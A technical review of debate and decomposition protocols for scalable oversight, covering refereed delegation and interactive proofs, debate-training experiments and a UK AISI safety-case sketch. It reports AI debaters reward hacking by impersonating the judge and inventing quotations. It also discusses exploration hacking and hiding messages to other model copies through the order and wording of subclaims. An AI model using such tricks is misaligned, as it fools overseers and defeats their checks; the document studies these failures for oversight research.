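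Chen and colleagues show how much such an assumption can reduce the number of oracle queries. They suppose that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions in a computation and another that encodes all the answers. The checker picks a random point and compares the second polynomial's value there with the oracle's answer. If any of the encoded answers is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ, so one query is enough however fragile the computation is.

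This works for a database because a standard method extends any table of yes-or-no entries to a low-degree polynomial. A person's answers are harder to extend because the random point usually falls between the real questions and can't be put into words. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Researchers who used such a model in place of a person would still have to show that it judges the disputed leaves as people would.

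## Is a second debater needed at all?

In FBS debate, Bob draws subclaims by a fixed rule and doesn't need to know which answers are false, so he may not be needed. One test is to replace him with a public lottery. Alice commits to her answers, a program calculates the weights, and a random draw that nobody controls picks the subclaim she has to defend. If the guarantee still holds, the protocol is decomposition with spot checks, and the second debater is optional.

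### The lottery test

FBS debate loses nothing if a lottery replaces Bob. Its proof needs Alice to answer before the draw and the draw to have the right probabilities, and a lottery meets both conditions. The other protocols depend on Bob to different degrees.

| Protocol | What Bob does | With a lottery in his place |
|---|---|---|
| Halving a ledger of 1,024 transactions | Picks the half that contains the error | Reaches the error 1 time in 1,024, instead of every time |
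| Full transcript of a million steps | Names a wrong step | Finds a single wrong step 1 time in a million, instead of every time |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true | Does not work, but FBS debate handles the same problems |
| FBS debate | Makes a weighted draw | Catches a wrong answer at least 1 time in ρ^d, as before |

Bob may still have a small role in FBS debate when an unusual aggregator makes the weights hard to calculate. Alice could supply the scores herself, but the program would then have to check that every sensitive block scores at least 1. If Bob finds one that scores less, he can name it, and the judge can confirm his objection by running the aggregator.

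### One AI and a robust computation

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed protocols that have no second debater. Alice claims that a long computation, which puts N questions to a human-judgement oracle, ends in "yes". The judge has a description of the computation but lacks the resources to run it or to ask people all N questions.

Their first condition is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers change. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition applies level by level. Someone changes a few answers at the first level, works out which questions now follow, answers those correctly, changes a few of those answers, and so on. Only the deliberate changes count towards the limit of εN.

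This condition can be demanding for research. Suppose a literature review begins by asking a person whether to include animal studies. A different answer counts as a single change, even though most of the later questions would then be about different papers. The review is robust only if it reaches the same conclusion with either answer.

One of the protocols works much like a lottery over a full transcript. Suppose there are a million questions and ε is 1%:

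1. Alice runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. She then sends the judge a short fingerprint of the record, called a hash tree. To make it, she compresses each entry with a cryptographic hash function, then compresses the results in pairs until one value is left. She can't change an entry later without changing the fingerprint, unless she breaks the hash function.
2. Using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, she proves that she knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to "yes". This proof takes the human answers in the record for granted.
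3. The judge picks 2/ε = 200 entries at random. Alice reveals them, along with the roughly 20 hashes that tie each one to the fingerprint, and the judge puts those 200 questions to people.

If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the probability that 200 answers picked at random are all right is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Picking 300 would reduce this to 5%. If no more than 1% are false, the false answers can't have changed the result.

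An Alice with unlimited computing power could break the hash function, so Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that don't use one. In these, the judge runs a test that reads only a few entries of the record and rejects any record that is far from supporting a "yes". But the judge has to get those entries from Alice, who might answer from a different record each time. So when later questions depend on earlier answers, she first sends a checksum for each level. The checksums are long enough that two records close to the true one can't share a checksum.

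The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. D is the depth of the computation, k is the number of levels of questions, and n is the length of the input.

| Condition | Human queries | Rounds of messages | Which dishonest Alice it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | 1/ε | D | Any |
| Robust, with later questions that depend on earlier answers | k/ε | kD | Any |
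| Robust, with a hash tree | 1/ε | Constant | One with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | log n | One with limited computing power |

### How robustness relates to stability

An ε-robust computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε, because Bob's program can give every answer the same score, 1/(εN), and every sensitive block will still score at least 1.

Equal scores add up to more than necessary when some answers matter more than others. For example, the drug is fit for use if its dose is safe and at least five of nine trials found that it works. Changing the answer about the dose reverses the verdict, so equal scores have to be 1 each and add up to 10, whereas ρ is 2.8. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people the same question. If nine people judge the dose and the majority decides, reversing the verdict takes at least five changed answers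 out of 18, and equal scores add up to only 3.6. This protects against isolated mistakes, but not against a mistake that most of the nine people share.

The larger difference is what the parties must have before they start. Li and colleagues call the two frameworks incomparable because Chen and colleagues fix the whole computation in advance, whereas FBS debate fixes only the aggregator and lets Alice invent the tree as she goes. In the tree with three levels of 99-way majority votes and a ρ of 4, Alice would have to record all 970,299 leaves before the full record could be checked. In FBS debate, she gives fewer than 60,000 answers across all the debates needed to catch a lie with 95% probability. But she must know the answers to large subclaims without writing out everything beneath them.

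Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when the judge has no description of the computation. This is a serious gap for scalable oversight, because someone who asks an AI whether caffeine improves learning usually doesn't have a complete procedure for finding out.

### When one random check covers everything

Under Chen and colleagues' second condition, a low-degree oracle, one query is enough because a single false answer affects almost every possible check.

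A simpler check shows the same effect. Suppose Alice claims that a table of numbers, C, is the product of two matrices, A and B. The judge picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, because each entry of Cr depends on a whole row of C. Five checks, each with a new r, miss the error at most 1 time in 32, while looking up five entries in a table of a million would almost certainly miss a single wrong one.

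The low-degree protocol is far more reliable. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible points to check, the probability that a false record goes undetected is at most about 3 in 10³¹. But the one query may take a lot of work, even for a database, which fits the condition better than human judgement does. The value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the judge trusts would have to calculate it from the whole database.

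### A person who checks one AI

Chen and colleagues treat the human answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who questions a single AI and sometimes makes mistakes when checking its replies.

In the main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organizer lists every requirement, for example that two particular sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. The organizer then picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If at least one of the J requirements fails, a correctly performed check catches the problem with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI writes.

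The organizer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q),

where q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is a lower limit on the chance that the organizer performs the check correctly. A failed check ends the review, and the organizer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. For a false claim, the score can't rise on average. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that the organizer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the AI adapts its replies.

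Suppose there are 100 requirements, δ is 5%, and the organizer performs 99.9% of checks correctly. A claim must pass 299 checks to be accepted, about three times as many as reading the whole list would take. If the schedule has no conflicts and the AI always cites the right entries, the theorem guarantees only a 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, chance of acceptance. The claim is an AND of 100 requirements, so random checks do badly for the same reason as in FBS debate. If every false claim broke at least ten requirements, 29 checks would be enough, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would rise to 97%.

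The organizer can also follow hunches. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the organizer makes a random check in each round with a probability fixed beforehand, and otherwise checks whatever looks suspicious. If half the rounds are random, the guarantee requires about twice as many passed checks as it would if all of them were, but the hunches may expose an error much sooner, as Bob's knowledge can in a debate.

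### Why disagreement is so useful

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover protocol with short proofs can verify every computation that queries a random oracle, a black box whose answers follow no pattern. This holds even if the protocol is interactive and only has to stop a dishonest prover with limited computing power.

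Chen and colleagues explain the obstacle with a computation whose result depends on every answer. Suppose it asks a million questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer reverses the result, and a judge who checks 1,000 answers at random will miss it 99.9% of the time. In the full-transcript version of doubly-efficient debate, Bob works out all million answers and names the false one, so the judge asks only one question. Moving this work to Bob is worthwhile for human judgement if an AI can predict people's answers accurately and with little compute. The judge can't rely on Alice's predictions alone, but can use Bob's because he gains by exposing her false answers.

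Feige and Kilian (1997) modeled competing provers who can send the judge private messages. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, applied the idea to cloud computing. In their setting, a client pays several servers to run the same program, and at least one server is honest. They built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and found it practical on live cloud servers. For a class of highly parallel computations, they also gave a one-round protocol that is secure even against a server with unlimited computing power. All one-round protocols then known for a single server were secure only against servers with limited power.

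Those protocols check programs that the client can specify exactly. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extends the approach to black boxes. Its example is a researcher who wants to know which of two AI models predicts protein interactions better. Testing one prediction may require making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them under an electron microscope.

The researcher draws a sample of proteins and asks two competing provers for the models' predictions and the true results. If the provers agree on everything, the researcher uses their figures. If they disagree, the researcher tests just one disputed value, which is enough to show which prover lied, and then accepts all of the other prover's figures. An earlier protocol with a single prover needs on the order of 100 experiments to estimate a model's error rate to within one percentage point.

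Sampling fails when the two models differ on very few inputs, so Canetti and colleagues use a version of halving. To add up a quantity over about a trillion inputs, one prover states the total for the whole set and for each half, and the other names a half whose total is false. They repeat this on the named half, and after 40 rounds one input is left for the researcher to check. This lets the researcher pick a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's while looking up the true answer for only one input. With a single prover, the researcher would have to look up the true answer for almost every input. But the provers may need exponential time, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid that.

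These results assume that at least one prover is honest. Competition may provide one, and Canetti and colleagues point to a refereed delegation protocol in commercial use that gives competing agents an incentive to be truthful. But if both provers report the same false value, the researcher has no disagreement to test. Two copies of one AI model could easily make the same mistake, which a lottery would still have its usual chance of finding.

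### When the second debater earns his cost

A second debater is worth adding when the argument is fragile and he can recognise a false step more often than random selection would find one, even if he is sometimes wrong. In the five-level tree, where each claim splits into four subclaims joined by AND and one leaf is false, suppose Bob has the same chance of choosing the right branch at every split.

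| Bob's chance at each split | Chance of reaching the false leaf | Debates needed to catch it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (lottery) | 0.1% | 3,067 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 95 |
| 75% | 23.7% | 12 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 4 |

A small advantage compounds over the levels. At 50%, Bob is twice as good as the lottery at each split, so he reaches the leaf 32 times as often.

Bob adds much less if the argument is robust. Suppose each claim needs a majority of its nine subclaims to be true, and Alice says all nine are. Choosing subclaims at random then has a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer within 56 debates, even though the tree has 59,049 leaves. A perfect Bob would spare the judge only 55 leaf checks per question, and the trainers would have to train him. If the argument is obfuscated, Bob can't tell the branches apart, so he does no better than random choice.

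Trainers who don't know which case they are in can toss a coin at the start of each debate to decide whether Bob or the lottery chooses the branches. This keeps at least half the chance that each would have of catching a lie alone. They should toss only once per debate, because if they tossed again at every split, a Bob who always chose wrongly could halve the lottery's chance at each level.

A skilled Bob can also seek out human errors that a lottery would hit only by chance. Suppose people misjudge 10 of the 1,024 leaves. Against an honest Alice, the lottery lands on one of those leaves in about 1% of debates, but a Bob who knows where people go wrong can steer every debate to one of them and win. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for ways to strengthen debate against such errors. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε, the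 share of errors to allow for, when many of the questions have no known right answer. The same difficulty affects any estimate of how often a judge will rule against an honest Alice.

A lottery also draws only from the subclaims that Alice wrote, so it provides no way to object that they fail to support her conclusion. The formal protocols leave that objection to the aggregator and the judge, but in ordinary-language debates Bob can raise it himself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination while still avoiding obfuscated arguments.

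## What is known from real models and human judges?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares recursive debate, plain debate and plain decomposition on the same questions. One team has trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, but the models did not learn to play it well. In other recent experiments, a weak judge sees a solution and a criticism of it, or two opposing arguments, without a claim tree. These experiments suggest that an opponent can help, but provide very little evidence about errors that neither debater can find.

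### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou took their questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on passages of up to several thousand words. Alice claims that one of the answers is right, and she and her opponent debate the claim down a tree of subclaims. At the leaf, larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) judge in place of a human.

Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alice trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Bob trained on subclaims labeled true or false, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between his probability and the truth. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with Bob updating every round and Alice every fifth round.

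Neither Alice nor Bob improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his penalty rose and fell without a clear trend. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, Alice's first subclaim did not represent her main claim, and her next one had no direct connection to the first. Bob's estimates were near 50% at every level, although he had the whole passage in his prompt.

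Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory without models learning to be honest when they play it, which seems right. They also call the failure structural rather than a result of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. If Alice can't write a relevant subclaim, she can't learn whether honest subclaims are rewarded. The trees were shallow, and the team built no test with deliberately hidden flaws. Bob also learned from labels rather than from his payoffs, so his training bypassed the rules of the game. The paper describes two baselines, a model that answers directly and a recursive debate in which Bob picks the branch, but reports no accuracy for either.

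### A solution and a critic

Larger models have learned a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another AI assigns the rewards.) The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

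When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. When Bob trained with her, the impersonation did not appear, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because trainers couldn't tell when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

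Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting him to 150 words or fewer prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will end in judge-hacking unless the rules restrict the players. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms.

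A claim tree would restrict the debaters in another way, by showing the judge only the disputed step. Kenton and colleagues did not try this, but they asked Alice, without Bob, to write her solutions as numbered steps with a length limit on each. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then fell quickly. This tested formatting more than decomposition, because the judge still had to assess the whole solution.

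The judge's task also differed from the one in the theory. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. If Bob found a real error in step 7, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong, so narrowing the dispute saves the judge much less work.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic is useful. Alice answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and Bob, the critic, may agree or disagree with her. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments. They compared this with consultancy, in which Alice defends her answer without a critic.

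Adding Bob improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

In the three successful pairings, Bob was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked his objections. In the other two, Bob was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking after Bob had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But the pattern fits the comparison between Bob and a lottery, in which Bob is worth using only if he knows something that random selection would not find.

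Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from Bob's first criticism. This is weak evidence against recursion, because the judge could already see the whole answer. Further rounds should matter more when the full argument is too long to read, which these tasks did not test.

Developers have already used criticism of criticism in large-scale training. Li and colleagues cite the training of the mathematical model DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues, 2025) as an example that resembles debate. One model criticises a proof, and another criticises the criticism. The second critic checks whether the first has invented flaws, which was a problem in the Google DeepMind experiments. This training does not test recursive debate, because the critics do not split the proof into a tree of subclaims.

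### Cooperation in place of a contest

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a method based on human mediation. In that method, two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's, for up to five turns. In debate, the models must defend their original answers throughout.

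The questions came from three hard tests: GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers more than 100 subjects. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which one model was right and the other wrong. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the tests and judges.

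| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model's first answer, without a judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Debate did no better than that. Disagreement resolution did better, but on average it was slightly less accurate than always taking the stronger model's first answer.

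The judge also had almost no effect on the result, accepting 605 of the 607 answers the models agreed on. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how well two cooperative models can correct each other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest. If one of them wanted to mislead, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the answer was right, and the judge would probably accept it anyway.

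Disagreement resolution is somewhat like decomposition, since looking for a crux narrows a dispute to one point, and neither model has a stake in the outcome. But unlike in debate, the models both looked for a crux and could change their minds, so either difference could explain the gain over debate. When the GPT-4o and Claude pair had stronger judges, debate did better than disagreement resolution by about three to four points.

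### Human judges

Most of these experiments use AI judges, which may be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from non-experts. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

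Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. When one AI argued for one answer and the person could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI judges had mixed results with the same kind of debate. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

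The starting figure is low because Carro and colleagues had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. The result therefore suggests that a short debate can move people away from a false belief, but more than 40% of the judges ended with the wrong answer. The OpenAI team had wanted its judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

The best-known debate studies of 2023 and 2024 did not test claim trees either. Kenton and colleagues report that Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. They also report that Khan and colleagues (2024) had good results when the judge could not see the text under discussion, and that an earlier study led by Kenton (2024) had mixed results when nothing was hidden. Quanta Magazine describes what appears to be the Khan experiment, reporting that AI judges were right 76% of the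 time with persuasive debaters and 54% of the time without a debate.

### Why such studies may miss hidden errors

An obfuscated argument takes many words to make. In OpenAI's physics debates, even the honest argument trees were far too large to fit into three turns of 100 words. UK AISI notes that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and simple protocols with little recursion. A debater who can quote the passage has less need for a long chain of claims, and a dishonest debater has fewer steps in which to hide an error.

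Irving made a similar complaint in the comments under his post with Brown-Cohen. He wrote that experiments since the physics debates had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so researchers had not done enough work on the details. He hoped to see more experiments with people, and datasets built to bring out obfuscated arguments.

Barnes replied that she wanted well-trained, better-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate. She would ask whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many judgements, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said this high standard had distinguished her experiments from some later ones.

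A few very careful debates can reveal more about hidden errors than a large study in which judges are often wrong for other reasons. Suppose obfuscated arguments cause 5 extra errors in every 100 questions. If judges are otherwise right 76% of the time, the extra errors are hard to see, because chance alone typically moves the result of a 100-question study by about four points. If judges are otherwise right 99% of the time, they make six errors instead of the usual one, and chance would produce six or more in fewer than one study in 1,000.

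### What a fair comparison would look like

To find out whether combining decomposition and debate helps, researchers would need to test each idea with and without the other.

| | No opponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No claim tree | Alice answers and defends her answer | Bob criticises her answer |
| Claim tree | Independent copies answer the subclaims, or a lottery picks leaves to check | Bob picks the branches or estimates probabilities |

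If the benefits of the claim tree and of Bob, the critic, simply add up, Bob will improve accuracy by the same amount with or without the tree. If the combination does something new, he will improve it by more with the tree. Kenton and colleagues tested both conditions that lack a tree, one with a critic and one without. Their numbered steps roughly approximated a claim tree without a critic, but they did not combine the steps with a critic.

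All four versions should use the same questions, the same starting model, and the same total computation, including training. Guan and Hou planned their baselines this way and also matched the depth and width of the trees. The judge should have the same information and time in each version. If a person has an hour per question and checking a leaf takes five minutes, a method that uses leaves allows 12 checks, while in a plain debate the person can spend the hour reading. Without such a limit, a lottery could look as good as a skilled Bob only because someone checked hundreds more leaves.

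Debaters should also be free to choose their own positions. Elasky and colleagues point out that consultancy looks artificially weak when experimenters make a model defend an answer it would not have given.

Overall accuracy is not enough to measure the result, because a judge who approves everything will look accurate if most answers are right. Researchers should separately report how often the judge accepts false claims (soundness) and how often the judge rejects true ones (completeness), and track both rates throughout training.

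The most informative questions would have errors in known places. Some errors should be ones the debaters can recognise, such as a false lemma in a proof, and others should be ones neither can find, such as a false claim about which range contains a factor of a large number. The theory predicts that a Bob who picks the branches would do much better than a lottery on the false lemma and no better on the factors. In prover-estimator debate, Bob should be able to resist both false arguments, but he could also defeat honest Alice if her true argument is fragile. Researchers who recorded ρ and the depth of each tree could check whether rewards and detection rates change with them as the proofs predict.

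### Advice for training

Brown-Cohen and Irving think the rules of their protocol, as written, may be too restrictive for a working training method, so they list the features that seem worth keeping: the debaters have unequal roles, Bob states probabilities, Alice is rewarded for exposing a contradiction between his estimates, and the judge decides only the last claim.

Stated probabilities might correct a problem in the mathematics experiments. Kenton and colleagues told one version of Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because attacking got him a higher reward. He also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in the problems. In prover-estimator debate, Bob is penalized for denying a true claim if Alice's argument is stable, so he has a reason to admit that she is right.

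The theorists also advise updating Bob more often than Alice. Guan and Hou did so, but their models were too weak to show whether it helped. Kenton and colleagues trained both roles at once, splitting each batch about evenly between them, and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. In early experiments, using a critic that wasn't updated during training worked no better than using no critic. This supports the idea that Bob has to adapt, but it doesn't show how much faster than Alice he should learn.

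Guan and Hou recommend building up to the full game in stages. Trainers would first check that the judge gives consistent answers about simple leaf claims, then train Bob on a fixed collection of coherent subclaims until his probabilities are reliable. Next, they would restrict Alice to a few types of subclaim, such as a quotation that supports an answer. They would then train Alice and Bob together, and finally run tests with hidden flaws. This order would at least separate a failure of the rules from a failure to write sensible subclaims.

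### From a proof to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that has trained through debate and carries out AI research in an isolated data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The argument rests on four claims:

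- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
- The error rate stays low once the system is in use, because training continues.
- A small number of errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, and only under certain assumptions. UK AISI says the overall argument "isn't that strong with current techniques". Its sketch is useful mostly as a list of what must be true for a proof about debate to apply to a real system.

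**Good human input.** The sketch compares debate with an ideal process in which the judge considers every branch of the tree. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers with less effort, so it can be no better than that process. Random mistakes by the judge should average out during training, but systematic ones will not. UK AISI suggests testing people in fields such as mathematics, where researchers know the right answers, but warns that the results may not carry over to other fields. In practice, a model would often simulate the judge and could make errors of its own.

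The reader who asked Irving about people's distrust of claims with a negative tone thought Bob would have no defence against it. Suppose people readily believe that nine in ten patients survive an operation but doubt that one in ten die. Bob gives the first claim a probability of 95%, and Alice offers the second as her only subclaim. If Bob also gives the second 95%, Alice says this is too high and the biased judge agrees. If he predicts the bias and gives it 10%, his estimates contradict each other and Alice collects the reward for the contradiction.

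Irving replied that safety depends on whether the full process would be safe, even with small disturbances, and on whether training for debate reproduces that process. Systematic bias threatens the safety of the full process. UK AISI cites a possible defence from Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, in which debaters could block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Such a rule would need to stop a dishonest Alice from blocking the question that would expose her.

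Irving was particularly concerned about automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. Using several judges may reduce some errors. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges gave a significant improvement.

Trainers can see when rewards stop improving, but this does not show that the debaters have found the best strategies and reached equilibrium. The sketch cites a result that computers can efficiently solve small Stackelberg games when every strategy can be listed in a table, but nobody can list a neural network's strategies this way.

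In the mathematics experiments, Bob's reward may have levelled off because of what the judge would believe, before he had used everything he could learn. He stopped making clear progress after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%, and their strategies did not cycle, which looks like an equilibrium. But when Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately on the right answers, he learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately. Teaching him to convince the judge of the truth was much slower.

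A model might also avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce them. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test is to stop training Alice while continuing to train Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, but UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

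Using one model for both roles is a natural way to ensure that Bob knows what Alice knows, but it may not be enough. Suppose Alice multiplies two large primes in her private reasoning and shows Bob only the product. Bob has the same abilities but still can't factor the number, while Alice knows which range contains each factor.

Bob would also have to see her reasoning. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters shared all their parameters, but neither could read the other's private reasoning. When debaters share parameters, learning one role can interfere with learning the other. Separate models avoid this but take twice the memory, and their knowledge may diverge.

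**Subclaims should not carry hidden messages.** Even if Alice always tells the truth, she can usually split a claim in many acceptable ways, and the rules don't determine which one she uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem to future work and cite *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025), which is about blocking malicious use of such choices.

The order of the subclaims is the simplest example. Alice can list four subclaims in 24 ways, so over five levels she can choose among almost eight million sequences. Each sequence could carry a different message to another copy of the model that reads the transcript, even if every claim in it is true. Trainers could shuffle the subclaims before anyone else saw them, but Alice could still send messages through which true subclaims she chooses and how she words them.
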